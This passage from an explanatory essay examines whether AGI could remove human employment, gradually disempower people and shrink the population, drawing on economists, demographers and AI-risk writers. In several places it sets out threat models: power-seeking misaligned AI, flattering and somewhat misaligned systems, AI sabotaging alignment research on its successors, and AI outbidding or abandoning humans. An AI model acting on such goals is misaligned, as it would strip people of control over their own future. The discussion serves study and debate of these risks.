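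Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. Individual workers could still lose a lot, particularly if compute is plentiful and progress depends on sudden improvements in software. Someone whose skills are still needed might earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as software can do the last of their tasks.

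The argument about a separate zone works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If farming also needs land, the people in the zone have to outbid the AGI economy for their fields, and they may fail. Restrepo accepts this, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett expects that expansion to reach a limit. If Barnett is right, Restrepo's guarantee could hold for a long time and then stop.

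### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI's ability to do paid work has improved very quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest public model had reached 41.3%, though it still fell short on more than half of the projects. The index covers only projects that a freelancer can complete on a computer, so it leaves out plumbing, nursing and most of what an employee does between projects.

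The US job market as a whole shows much less sign of change. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. But unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest level since January 2025, and the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low because fewer immigrants are arriving. According to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, the labor force had shrunk by a million people in a year, and hourly wages had risen by 3% while prices had risen by 3.7%. The lost jobs, smaller labor force and lagging wages could have many causes besides AI, and such low unemployment is hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers.

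The most direct count comes from the bank Goldman Sachs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 construction jobs building data centers. The layoffs have averaged about 5,000 a month since May 2023, in a country where employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace people without announcing it.

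The effects are clearer in particular occupations. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman sees damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and tech, with young tech workers suffering most. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, describes a Stanford study of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which estimated that their employment was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, a count of layoffs will miss most of the effect.

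Goldman expects more AI layoffs, many of them during a recession, because companies have historically saved cuts due to automation for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). It also expects companies to keep hiring and firing few people for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Even if AI displaced one worker in eleven, most paid roles would remain, and many of those displaced would presumably find other work.

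Unemployment of 4% is not strong evidence against the horse comparison. In 1915 America had more horses than ever before, and the machines that would replace them were already on sale. But Tabarrok would also predict today's low unemployment. Employment figures will be more informative once AI can do most remote projects and robots can do a good deal of physical work. If employment and real wages are still holding up then, his case will look much stronger.

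### Work for which buyers want a human

Some paid roles could survive even if machines did everything better and more cheaply, because the customer wants a person to do them. Chess programs have played far better than any human for decades, yet top players still earn a living. Horses are a similar case. Kilby reports that the United States had about 9.2 million of them by 2003, roughly three times the number of horses and mules in 1960. Recreation, where tractors can't replace horses, accounted for most of the recovery.

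Whether people could lose every paid role depends on whether customers want a human as such or qualities that people now happen to provide. Restrepo doubts that they want a human as such. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He assumes that enough computing can make up for any missing "human touch". If so, the cost of that computing limits what a human therapist can earn. But if a customer will accept only a human, no amount of computing can substitute for one, and the limit on wages disappears.

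The preference wouldn't need to be very strong to matter. If the economy grew a hundredfold and buyers spent 2% of their income on work that only humans could do, the people who did that work would earn twice as much as the whole world earns today. Split among everyone of working age, that income would provide a good living at today's prices, but it might not if AI had made food and land much more expensive. The jobs might also go to a few people, as in chess, where millions of fans follow a small number of professionals.

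Other roles may last because the law requires a human or because people don't yet trust a machine. Barnett expects distrust to protect jobs in government and management for a while. That protection would weaken as AI built up a record of good decisions, and legislatures could repeal laws that reserved jobs for humans.

All of these roles require customers who can pay. People who owned nothing could sing to one another and cut each other's hair, but they would still have to buy food. If machines grew it on other people's land, at least some of them would have to sell something the landowners wanted.

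## What disempowerment means and how it could happen without a takeover

Losing all paid work wouldn't by itself leave people powerless. Retired people have no jobs, yet they vote, own homes and shares, and choose what to buy. But they live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to receive pensions later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if machines could replace those workers too. It argues that people could gradually lose control of their civilization even if no AI system ever tried to take control.

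They use "disempowerment" to mean that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Whether a future fits this definition depends heavily on what "meaningfully" covers. In future C, everyone lives very well and nobody decides anything important. People there still have some control over their private lives, such as what they eat and whom they see. They count as disempowered only if the outcomes that matter are larger ones, such as what the rest of the economy produces and what the law allows.

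### The argument in six claims

The argument consists of six claims, with the first five serving as premises and the sixth as the conclusion:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for instance by voting and buying, and also implicitly, because the systems need human labor and thought.
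3. If AI replaces human labor and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so losing control of one makes it harder to keep control of the others.
6. If several systems drift at once, people will probably end up disempowered, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

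People exercise explicit control on purpose, for example by voting out a government or taking their business elsewhere. Implicit control works without anyone intending it. Even a dictator who holds no elections needs taxpayers healthy enough to work and soldiers willing to obey, which limits how badly he can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

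There is some historical evidence that being needed protects people. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, critiqued the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and one commenter on the critique observed that even terrible governments mostly haven't starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. But the protection is far from complete. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, while depending on the survivors to grow rice.

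Rentier states, which live on income from something like oil rather than taxes, are a closer comparison. Many of them are autocracies, as the argument would predict. Norway has stayed democratic since it found oil in 1969, but it already had strong democratic institutions by then. Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and a state with AGI and capable robots might not.

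The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises. The premises describe forces that push people out of power, but these would "probably" succeed only if they were stronger than the opposing forces, such as elections, regulation and the self-interest of whoever still has power. Most of the criticism is about how strong those opposing forces are.

### From an insurance office to a government

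Suppose an insurance company replaces 10,000 employees with AI because its competitors have done so and can now charge less. The employees lose their wages, so shops have less reason to cater to them. The employees also can no longer delay a bad decision at work by refusing to carry it out.

The government used to tax their wages and now taxes the insurer's profits. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, taxes on wages might fall from 80% of its revenue to 10%. The former employees can still vote for limits on AI, but those limits would now threaten most of the government's income. Neglecting the voters' health and education would barely reduce that income. Ministers also begin to ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, which leaves fewer officials in a position to object.

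The insurer can spend some of its extra profit on lobbying and winning over the public. By then, AI may be producing most news and entertainment and serving as a companion to many people. If its stories portray human decision-makers as slow and unreliable (which may be accurate), protecting human jobs starts to look selfish. Voters ask for fewer limits on automation, the insurer automates more of its work, and its former employees have even less influence the next time those limits are debated.

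Nobody in this example set out to disempower anyone, and every step could be legal. A manager who refused to automate would have lost customers to a competitor who automated. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition at every level, so people who give in to the pressure eventually displace those who resist it.

One of them, David Duvenaud, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals. He expects people to become such slow and unreliable links in fast automated processes that involving them will seem irresponsible. An employer might turn down a human worker at any wage because of the delays and errors the worker would add, which comparative advantage doesn't account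 for. He also expects investors to stop paying for universities once automation offers a better return, which would make the change hard to reverse.

The example also shows where the process might fail. The insurer's customers are still people. A government whose economy has grown a hundredfold could look after its citizens with a small part of its revenue, and if elections still work, politicians have a reason to do so.

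### Losing a share and losing a living

Relative disempowerment means people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards nothing, as in C. Absolute disempowerment means people cannot meet even their basic needs in an otherwise wealthy economy, as in D.

People could become relatively disempowered while their incomes rose every year, and they could not tell from their own finances. Suppose that human income grows by 2% a year and the whole economy by 20%. After 29 years, people earn 78% more than at the start, but their share of all income has fallen from 100% to 0.9%.

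Whether they can still make a living depends on prices. If machines bid for land and energy and the price of food rises by 5% a year, the same people can buy only 43% as much food as before, despite their higher incomes. The human share of income is the same in both cases, so it measures relative disempowerment fairly well but is a poor guide to whether absolute disempowerment is close.

The distinction matters because people use the same word for both outcomes. The philosopher Leonard Dung has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One critic complained that this could mean a world in which people receive less than 1% of all income but live well, which the critic considered acceptable and more or less the default, or a world of permanent poverty and oppression, which would be much worse and less likely. Dung replied that he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction.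 (Whether the comfortable version is acceptable is a separate dispute.)

### How this differs from a takeover

Dung's argument is about takeover. He thinks that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that competition and failures to coordinate will lead somebody to build it. He expects some of this AI to have goals its designers didn't want, because alignment is hard and many groups may be building powerful AI. He thinks such AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a very wide range of goals. He concludes that if AI can disempower humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

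Good evidence that AI systems will never seek power would defeat Dung's argument but leave the argument about gradual disempowerment mostly intact, because only Dung's depends on an AI system trying to take power. The remedies also differ. A law reserving certain jobs for humans might slow gradual disempowerment but would do little to stop a hostile superintelligence.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that many arguments about takeover try to show that AI will gain power, but only assume that people must then lose it. Power can mean the ability to make others do things (*power-over*) or the ability to get things done (*power-to*). You lose something when somebody gains illegitimate power over you, but you may lose nothing when they only become able to do more. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains wealth and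 the power that comes with it, and patients regain their health.

The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal, and that is a point about power-to. To show that people would lose, one has to explain how AI's gain would harm them. Bales distinguishes three kinds of harm, which fit the imagined futures as follows:

| Kind of disempowerment | What happens | Where it appears |
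|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI uses illegitimate power over people | B, if the keepers control the residents' lives |
| Incapacitation | People can't get what they need to build good lives | D |
| Disenfranchisement | People have no say in how civilization develops | C, and probably B and D |

Bales thinks domination requires AI of intermediate ability. AI that is too weak can't control people, while AI that is strong enough may have no use for their labor and nothing to fear from them, and so little reason to control them. It might still incapacitate them by taking the resources they live on, but this is likely only if no amount of resources would satisfy its goals. Disenfranchisement could be very mild, with people running the Earth well while AI controls the rest of the galaxy. Bales accepts that some people wouldn't call this disempowerment.

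He also doubts that AI would necessarily use force, because trade often takes fewer resources and is less risky than war. One of Dung's critics made the same point. But even rational bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about their chances of winning a war. If the AI side thought it had a 99% chance of winning and the human side thought its own chance was 50%, and each insisted on at least as much as it expected to get by fighting, together they would demand 149% of what was available.

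Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI is vastly more capable than people and has unlimited goals, but that the arguments for expecting such AI are speculative. AI has become much more capable since he wrote in April 2024, which makes the first assumption more plausible but doesn't show that AI will have unlimited goals.

Bales's distinction is also a good test of gradual disempowerment, because AI could do far more than it does now without people being able to do any less. Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation of how AI's gain becomes people's loss. If part of your influence comes from others needing you, you lose that part when something else can do your job, even if it never takes anything from you. Bales mentions that many AI systems with modest goals might together use up what people need, much as locusts can strip a field, but he leaves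 the question for another paper.

Institutions may need to change before AI can replace people in them. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are too unreliable for a sudden takeover to be likely. He describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo started in Phoenix suburbs with new roads on a grid and predictable sunshine, and had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. He expects companies to make other AI reliable largely by rebuilding human work around it, and this worries him more than a rebellion. If he is right, workplaces may become worse for the people still working there as they are adapted to suit machines.

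### Would the people who own AI lose control too?

Davidson mainly objects that people could lose their wages without losing economic power. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems are paid, competition between copies should drive their wages down to roughly the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them little to save. If they somehow earn much more than that, governments can take more than half of it in tax and give the money to people. Human owners wouldn't need to be good at investing, since they could have AI do it for them.

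He accepts that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to benefit much. He therefore expects economic power to become highly concentrated among humans, which is different from all humans losing it.

Jan Kulveit replied that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on investments or welfare depend on the state more than workers do. Someone answering on his behalf gave the example that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The same person noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they mainly help rich humans with access to the best investments. That answer supports Davidson's forecast of concentrated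 wealth, which offers little reassurance to people outside the small group of owners.

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of it, but people will have the money, so producers will have to make what people want. Kulveit objects that what people want depends largely on culture. He claims that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson answers that people would own the AI that produces culture, and could control it that way.

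Another commenter gave a better reason to doubt that AI-made culture would overwhelm people. Attention is limited, so a group with only 1% of the resources for producing content might make things about as engaging as a group with 99%, and people could choose whichever they preferred. The argument holds only if somebody keeps funding the smaller group and people's preferences haven't already changed.

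The sharpest disagreement is about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the head of an AI company would lose power if AI did what they wanted. They could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is collected or spent. AI that served the state as a whole could leave its human leaders in the same position, approving decisions they no longer shape. AI that served the president personally would avoid this, but it would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit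 expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

Kings are a questionable example of losing power gradually. One commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed after he defied Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. The commenter thought this looked more like AI violently taking over some countries and the rest then surrendering.

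One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might also give up power knowingly. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting their AI do as it pleases afterwards. Anyone who refused would be at a disadvantage and might lose their power before the hundred years were over. Davidson replied that leaders could instead hand over to AI that represented their interests. The co-author expects such AI to be less competitive, so people might not use it even if they knew how to build it.

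### How much depends on the meaning of "aligned"

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. Kulveit disagrees if "aligned" has its ordinary meaning, which he describes as doing what the developer wants and resolving conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He would agree only if the word meant something far more demanding, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

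Davidson and Kulveit disagree partly about what "alignment" means, since an AI can be aligned with its owner and nobody else. But defining the word doesn't settle the disagreement, because Davidson says that even with Kulveit's weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is closer to Kulveit. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats alignment as only the first of two phases. In the second, people have to either keep effective control of the future, although AI is more capable and competitive than they are at essentially everything and by a growing margin, or plan for a good future that they don't control. He considers the latter possible but very hard, and thinks their chances are especially bad if they lose control by accident.

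Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticizing. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models for customers. The AI doesn't seek power but is somewhat misaligned, and anyone who wants to compete has to use it. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies find that truthful AI makes them look bad, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. In the end, people have to use superintelligent AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of the value to its own purposes.

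This convinced him more than he had expected, but he still doubts that such a large change is likely. One reason is that moderate misalignment may not last. Reasonably well-aligned AI systems could do a huge amount of research on making their successors better aligned. If they sabotaged that research instead, the danger would come from power-seeking AI after all. In rough notes, he guesses that all humans being disempowered even with the alignment problem solved is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a misalignment catastrophe. In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, partly because it finds them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI.

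For most people, it may not matter much which of them is right about the leaders. If a dozen people controlled everything, humanity wouldn't be disempowered in Davidson's sense, but everyone else would be. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to a small elite that never planned to seize it.

### Whether people would notice and resist

Davidson would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later because he thinks a gradual process leaves time to respond. People could watch it unfold, understand it better than anyone can now, and use AI to help deal with it, whereas a takeover or a coup may become obvious only when it is too late. Researchers interviewed for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published in October 2026, including one who calls it "a civilization-scale problem", want to start preparing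 now.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing disempowerment may not be enough to stop it. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, or use their culture to protect that position and their influence over the state. But companies that profit from automation would be trying to influence both the state and the culture, with more money each year. People would have to resist in the economy, politics and culture at once, using institutions that were already becoming less responsive to them.

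Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this account leaves out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He says the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show people almost as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI may be better at organizing, because many will be highly skilled professionals. He imagines a long conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

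Expectations alone could also change what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may act long before it could. Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more strongly and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy.

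These are good reasons to expect a less smooth process than *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, but they don't show that people would keep their power. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Conflict could also make things worse, for instance if a frightened government automated its police sooner. Differences between countries will protect people only if countries that adopt AI slowly can stay independent of the fast adopters.

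Much also depends on when people resist. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. If AI could already have written equally good ones, the studios could have ignored the strike. People who had lost their jobs would still have their votes, savings and numbers, but they could no longer threaten to stop working.

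## From having no role to having no people

People who can no longer go on strike or influence a government can still live and have children. Their numbers would collapse only if something else happened too. AI might outbid them for food and land, they might have too few children to replace themselves, or AI systems that controlled the world's resources might decide not to keep them alive.

### When AI outbids people for food and land

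In Barnett's argument about wages, machines eventually make food too expensive for people who live by working. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that humans probably wouldn't survive for long after losing control, even if every AI system initially did what its user wanted.

His reasoning starts with the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which pushes people to release more and more autonomous AI systems until no human really directs most of the economy. These systems need land, energy and materials, and by then most humans "cannot provide outputs that justify the physical inputs to sustain them". Once AI does the work and the fighting, rulers no longer need people or have to fear a revolt, and people receive less and less until they can't live on it.

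This account doesn't require anyone to want people dead. Cowen, responding to Kulveit and colleagues, saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans, and thought lasting checks and balances were more likely. Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't depend on collusion, and that rivalry between AI systems would make matters worse for people. He points out that monkeys survive because many people want them to and because people are currently rich enough to indulge that wish, not because of checks and balances among humans.

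Extinction might come well after the loss of control. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away. He put extinction 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult. Until robots improved, AI would still need people to do physical work.

The argument is weakest on property. Children and many pensioners can't justify their physical inputs either, and they live on what they own or what others give them. Someone who owns a farm can eat what it grows, however much an AI company would pay for the land. Someone who owns shares in that company gets richer as the company grows. Owners would starve only if they lost what they owned, which could happen through theft, bad bargains or taxes. If machines drove the price of a hectare up to $10 million, a 1% property tax would cost the farmer $100,000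 a year.

Mowshowitz expects human ownership of AI to mean little before long, because owners who insist on making the decisions will lose to owners who leave them to AI. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a reason human property might last. AI systems that trade with one another will probably want secure property rights, and as the human share of the economy shrinks, they would gain less from breaking the rules and seizing human property.

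People who own nothing and receive nothing would be in danger first. The Bengal famine of 1943 is a precedent. It killed two to three million people, although by the economist Amartya Sen's account there wasn't much less food than in earlier years. Wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what rural laborers could pay. Sen also argued that famines don't happen in working democracies, because governments there need votes. If he is right, people who lost their wages but kept their political influence would probably still eat. Bengal is an imperfect guide, though, because the price of rice eventually fell, while demand from AI might keep growing.

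The burden of feeding people also depends on how far the machine economy has spread. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, which would be a serious loss to an economy confined to Earth but a trivial one to an economy that had spread through the solar system.

### How fast a population shrinks when births fall

The human population could also dwindle even if everyone had plenty to eat. The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A population in a rich country replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman. According to Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, the global figure is closer to 2.2 because in poorer countries more girls die young and more parents choose to abort girls.

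World fertility has probably fallen below that level. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whom Thompson interviewed in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, thinks this happened in about 2023. The population is still growing because the large generations born decades ago haven't died yet. Fernández-Villaverde expects the population to peak around 2055.

Once that effect has worn off, each generation is smaller than the one before by the ratio of the fertility rate to the replacement rate. This gives a simple formula for how long a decline takes, where ln is the natural logarithm:

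generations = ln(start / end) / ln(replacement rate / fertility rate)

In *16 Fertility Scenarios* (2023), Robin Hanson assumed a peak of 10 billion people and generations of 25 years. He calculated that humanity would go extinct in 830 years if women averaged 1.0 children and in 1,660 years if they averaged 1.4. The first figure follows if the replacement rate is 2.0 and the decline ends with one person. Each generation is then half the size of the last, so the decline takes 33.2 generations. The second figure matches a fertility rate of about 1.41, since exactly 1.4 gives 1,610 years.

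The same assumptions show how much sooner the population would reach other thresholds:

| World fertility | Years to 100 million people | Years to 5,000 people | Years to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 320 | 1,020 | 1,610 |
| 1.0 | 170 | 520 | 830 |

A replacement rate of 2.2 would shorten these times, but generations of 30 years would lengthen them by a similar amount.

Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, predicts that AI will cause this kind of decline. According to NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025), he expects people to be reluctant to have children who are destined for unemployment. He warned that only 100 million people might remain "in 2300 or 2380" and attributed the number to demographers he didn't name.

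For the population to shrink 82-fold, from today's 8.2 billion to 100 million by 2300, the formula gives a required worldwide fertility of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 from now on, with or without AI. Fertility would actually have to be lower than that, because the formula leaves out the decades of growth still to come. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* (Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, 2013) follows each age group year by year, and its tables imply that fertility would have to be about 1.15 to 1.2 everywhere by 2050. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) assumes a slower change, with fertility drifting towards 1.2 only after 2100, which would still leave a billion people in 2340 and 500 million in 2380.

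Kak's number is therefore at the fast end of what demographers have modeled, but it isn't absurd. East Asia's fertility rate is already about 1.2, and the rate among Shanghai's registered population fell to 0.64 in 2003. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that in 2001 he would have expected Colombia's rate to be 1.7 or 1.8 by now, but it is 1.1. These rates all fell without AI, so if the world did follow them, that would be little evidence on whether Kak was right about the cause.

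### Why low birth rates would probably not reach zero

The calculations assume that fertility stays low for centuries. That could happen, and Spears and colleagues cite an estimate of a 90% chance that world fertility will still be below replacement in 2300. But the final population depends heavily on when a recovery starts. In their projections, the population settles at about 8 billion if fertility begins rising to the replacement rate in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if the rise begins in 2175.

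An average also hides differences between groups. Suppose a million people belong to a community that doubles every 25 years and whose children stay in it, while the world's other 10 billion people have children at Hanson's rate of 1.4 per woman. After 13 generations, or 325 years, the community would have 8 billion members and the rest of the world under 100 million. Hanson includes such insular subcultures among his scenarios, along with genes that make people want more children. Most communities might lose their young people to the surrounding culture, but the population could still recover if just one kept them and continued to grow.

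In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Scott Alexander dismisses outright the idea that low birth rates could lead to extinction. He relies on projections in which the population keeps growing until about 2100. Those projections now look too high, but the argument from differences between groups doesn't depend on them.

A study from Japan found that a population needs at least 2.7 children per woman to reliably avoid extinction in the long run (Fortune, 2025). This higher threshold allows for chance. A family line ends if one generation happens to have no children, or if none of its daughters become mothers. Among billions of people these accidents average out, so the threshold matters much more for a small population like the one in future B.

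### What AI could do to birth rates

Most of the 22% fall in the US birth rate since 2007 came before people had useful chatbots, which weakens Ferguson's suggestion that people are having fewer children because they sense their obsolescence. Fernández-Villaverde gives more weight to changing social norms spread by phones and social media, service jobs that made women more independent, longer education and expensive housing.

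AI could still make the decline worse by taking jobs. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) reviews evidence that unemployment and insecure contracts reduce births. In the United States, industrial robots hurt men's job prospects and made them less likely to marry, and more births took place outside marriage. Adserà expects AI to affect families in several ways and considers many of the effects ambiguous. For example, AI could make working hours more flexible for parents, or let employers monitor and contact them at all hours.

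These findings come from societies in which most people work and anyone who loses a job falls behind the others. If nobody had a job but everyone had an income, some of the usual reasons for having few children would disappear. Parents wouldn't have to sacrifice a career, and families might spend fewer years and less money preparing children for the job market. Hanson imagines parenthood as a "last career", one of the few meaningful activities that people are reluctant to leave to machines. Absolute disempowerment would presumably discourage births more, but even this isn't certain. Hanson lists poverty among the things that might raise fertility, since fertility fell as countries became rich.

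The best evidence that a consumer technology can lower births comes from smartphones. Until February 2011, AT&T was the only US carrier selling the iPhone, so *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compares births in places where AT&T had good mobile broadband with births elsewhere. Access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller declines at older ages. Coverage by two rival carriers, which didn't yet sell the phone, had no such effect. Myers and Hooper estimate that the spread of the iPhone explains a third to a half of the fall in the US birth rate.

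That is a large effect for a product that nobody designed to influence births. They suggest it arose because people spent less time together in person and had less sex. Daniel Hess argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that AI companions might have a similar effect. He also worries that AI will reduce young men's earnings, and thinks it will probably hurt birth rates, though he says the question is not yet settled.

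So far, few adults use chatbots this way. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports a Pew survey of more than 5,000 US adults in which 4% turned to chatbots for companionship, 6% thought chatbots helped their relationships, and 7% thought chatbots hurt them. The numbers are higher among the young. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30, in which about one in seven of those with a partner regularly talked to an AI that simulates a romantic partner. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* adds that a further 20–30% had at least tried it. Frequent users had less stable relationships, but people in unhappy relationships may be more likely to look for a companion elsewhere, and neither survey measured births.

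### The case that AI would raise human numbers

There is better evidence that people have more children when raising them becomes easier. In *Work from Home and Fertility*, Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how a lasting change in their ability to work from home would affect the number of children they planned to have. Women aged 20 to 39 who gained that ability would plan on 0.15 more children on average, and those who lost it 0.10 fewer. The researchers also estimate from actual births that, if the relationship they found is causal, the rise in remote work since the pandemic led to 68,000 additional American births in 2024.

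An extra 0.15 children per woman would close a little over a quarter of the gap between the US fertility rate of 1.57 and the replacement rate. Robots that did most childcare might close much more of it, but caring for children is hard to automate. Adserà describes a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK estimated that machines could take over 44% of the time people spend on housework within a decade, but only 28% of the time they spend on care. Hess notes that no robot can yet replace a human babysitter. Hanson thought robot nannies would have to arrive before a shrinking population shrank the economy and stopped innovation, but that deadline matters much less if AI can do research.

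Longer lives could also make the population larger. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* estimates countries' populations in 2050 if they had Japan's death rates, and if their fertility instead rose immediately to the replacement rate. In at least 28 countries and territories, the lower death rates would limit population decline more than the higher fertility would. Bulgaria, for example, had 6.9 million people in 2021. The UN expects it to have 5.5 million in 2050, but it would have 6.3 million with Japanese death rates and 5.9 million with replacement fertility.

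Over centuries, fertility affects population size far more than lifespan does. In the projections by Basten and colleagues, if fertility settles at 1.5, raising maximum life expectancy from 90 to 120 increases the population in 2300 from 0.7 to 1.1 billion. Raising fertility to 2.0 instead increases it to 9 billion. Even an end to aging would have a modest effect at first. More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* describes a study that projected Sweden's population if people stopped aging at 60. After 100 years, the projected population was only 22% larger than at the start, whereas with normal aging it would have been a third smaller.

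People who didn't age would still die in accidents. If one in a thousand died each year and nobody had children, the population would halve about every 700 years. The last generation in future E could then survive for millennia, giving its members plenty of time to change their minds about having children.

### Whether AI systems would choose to keep people

If people could not support themselves by working and did not control the resources they lived on, their survival would depend on the goals of the AI systems in charge. Optimists sometimes point out that horses lost their jobs and still exist. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that horses survived because some remained useful and people loved others. They add that even fewer real horses would be left if people could have bought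 artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate.

They apply the same two conditions to humans. People can't remain useful to a superintelligence, because it could get more out of the matter and energy they use by rearranging it. That leaves only the possibility that AI cares about people, and they think an AI built in a race between companies is unlikely to care even slightly.

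Vladimir Nesov agrees that survival depends on AI caring, but he thinks a little care would be enough. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he observes that endangered species tend to be the ones that take a lot of resources to preserve. A superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage would need few of its resources to preserve humanity and would have nothing to fear from it. It would also have no reason to treat people the way people treat farm animals, which suffer because people want something from them. He compares the goodwill required to how humans would probably feel about a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which few people would let die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. AI might acquire this much concern for people from training on human writing, or from partly successful work on alignment.

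Millidge illustrates how little would be enough by calculating that the equivalent of a billionth of the stars in the observable universe would give humanity hundreds of galaxies. Nesov cites an estimate that only about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and a billionth of those is four. With 100 billion stars in each, ten billion people would still have 40 stars apiece. For comparison, Millidge notes that rich societies spend around 0.1% of their income on foreign aid, a share a million times larger than a billionth.

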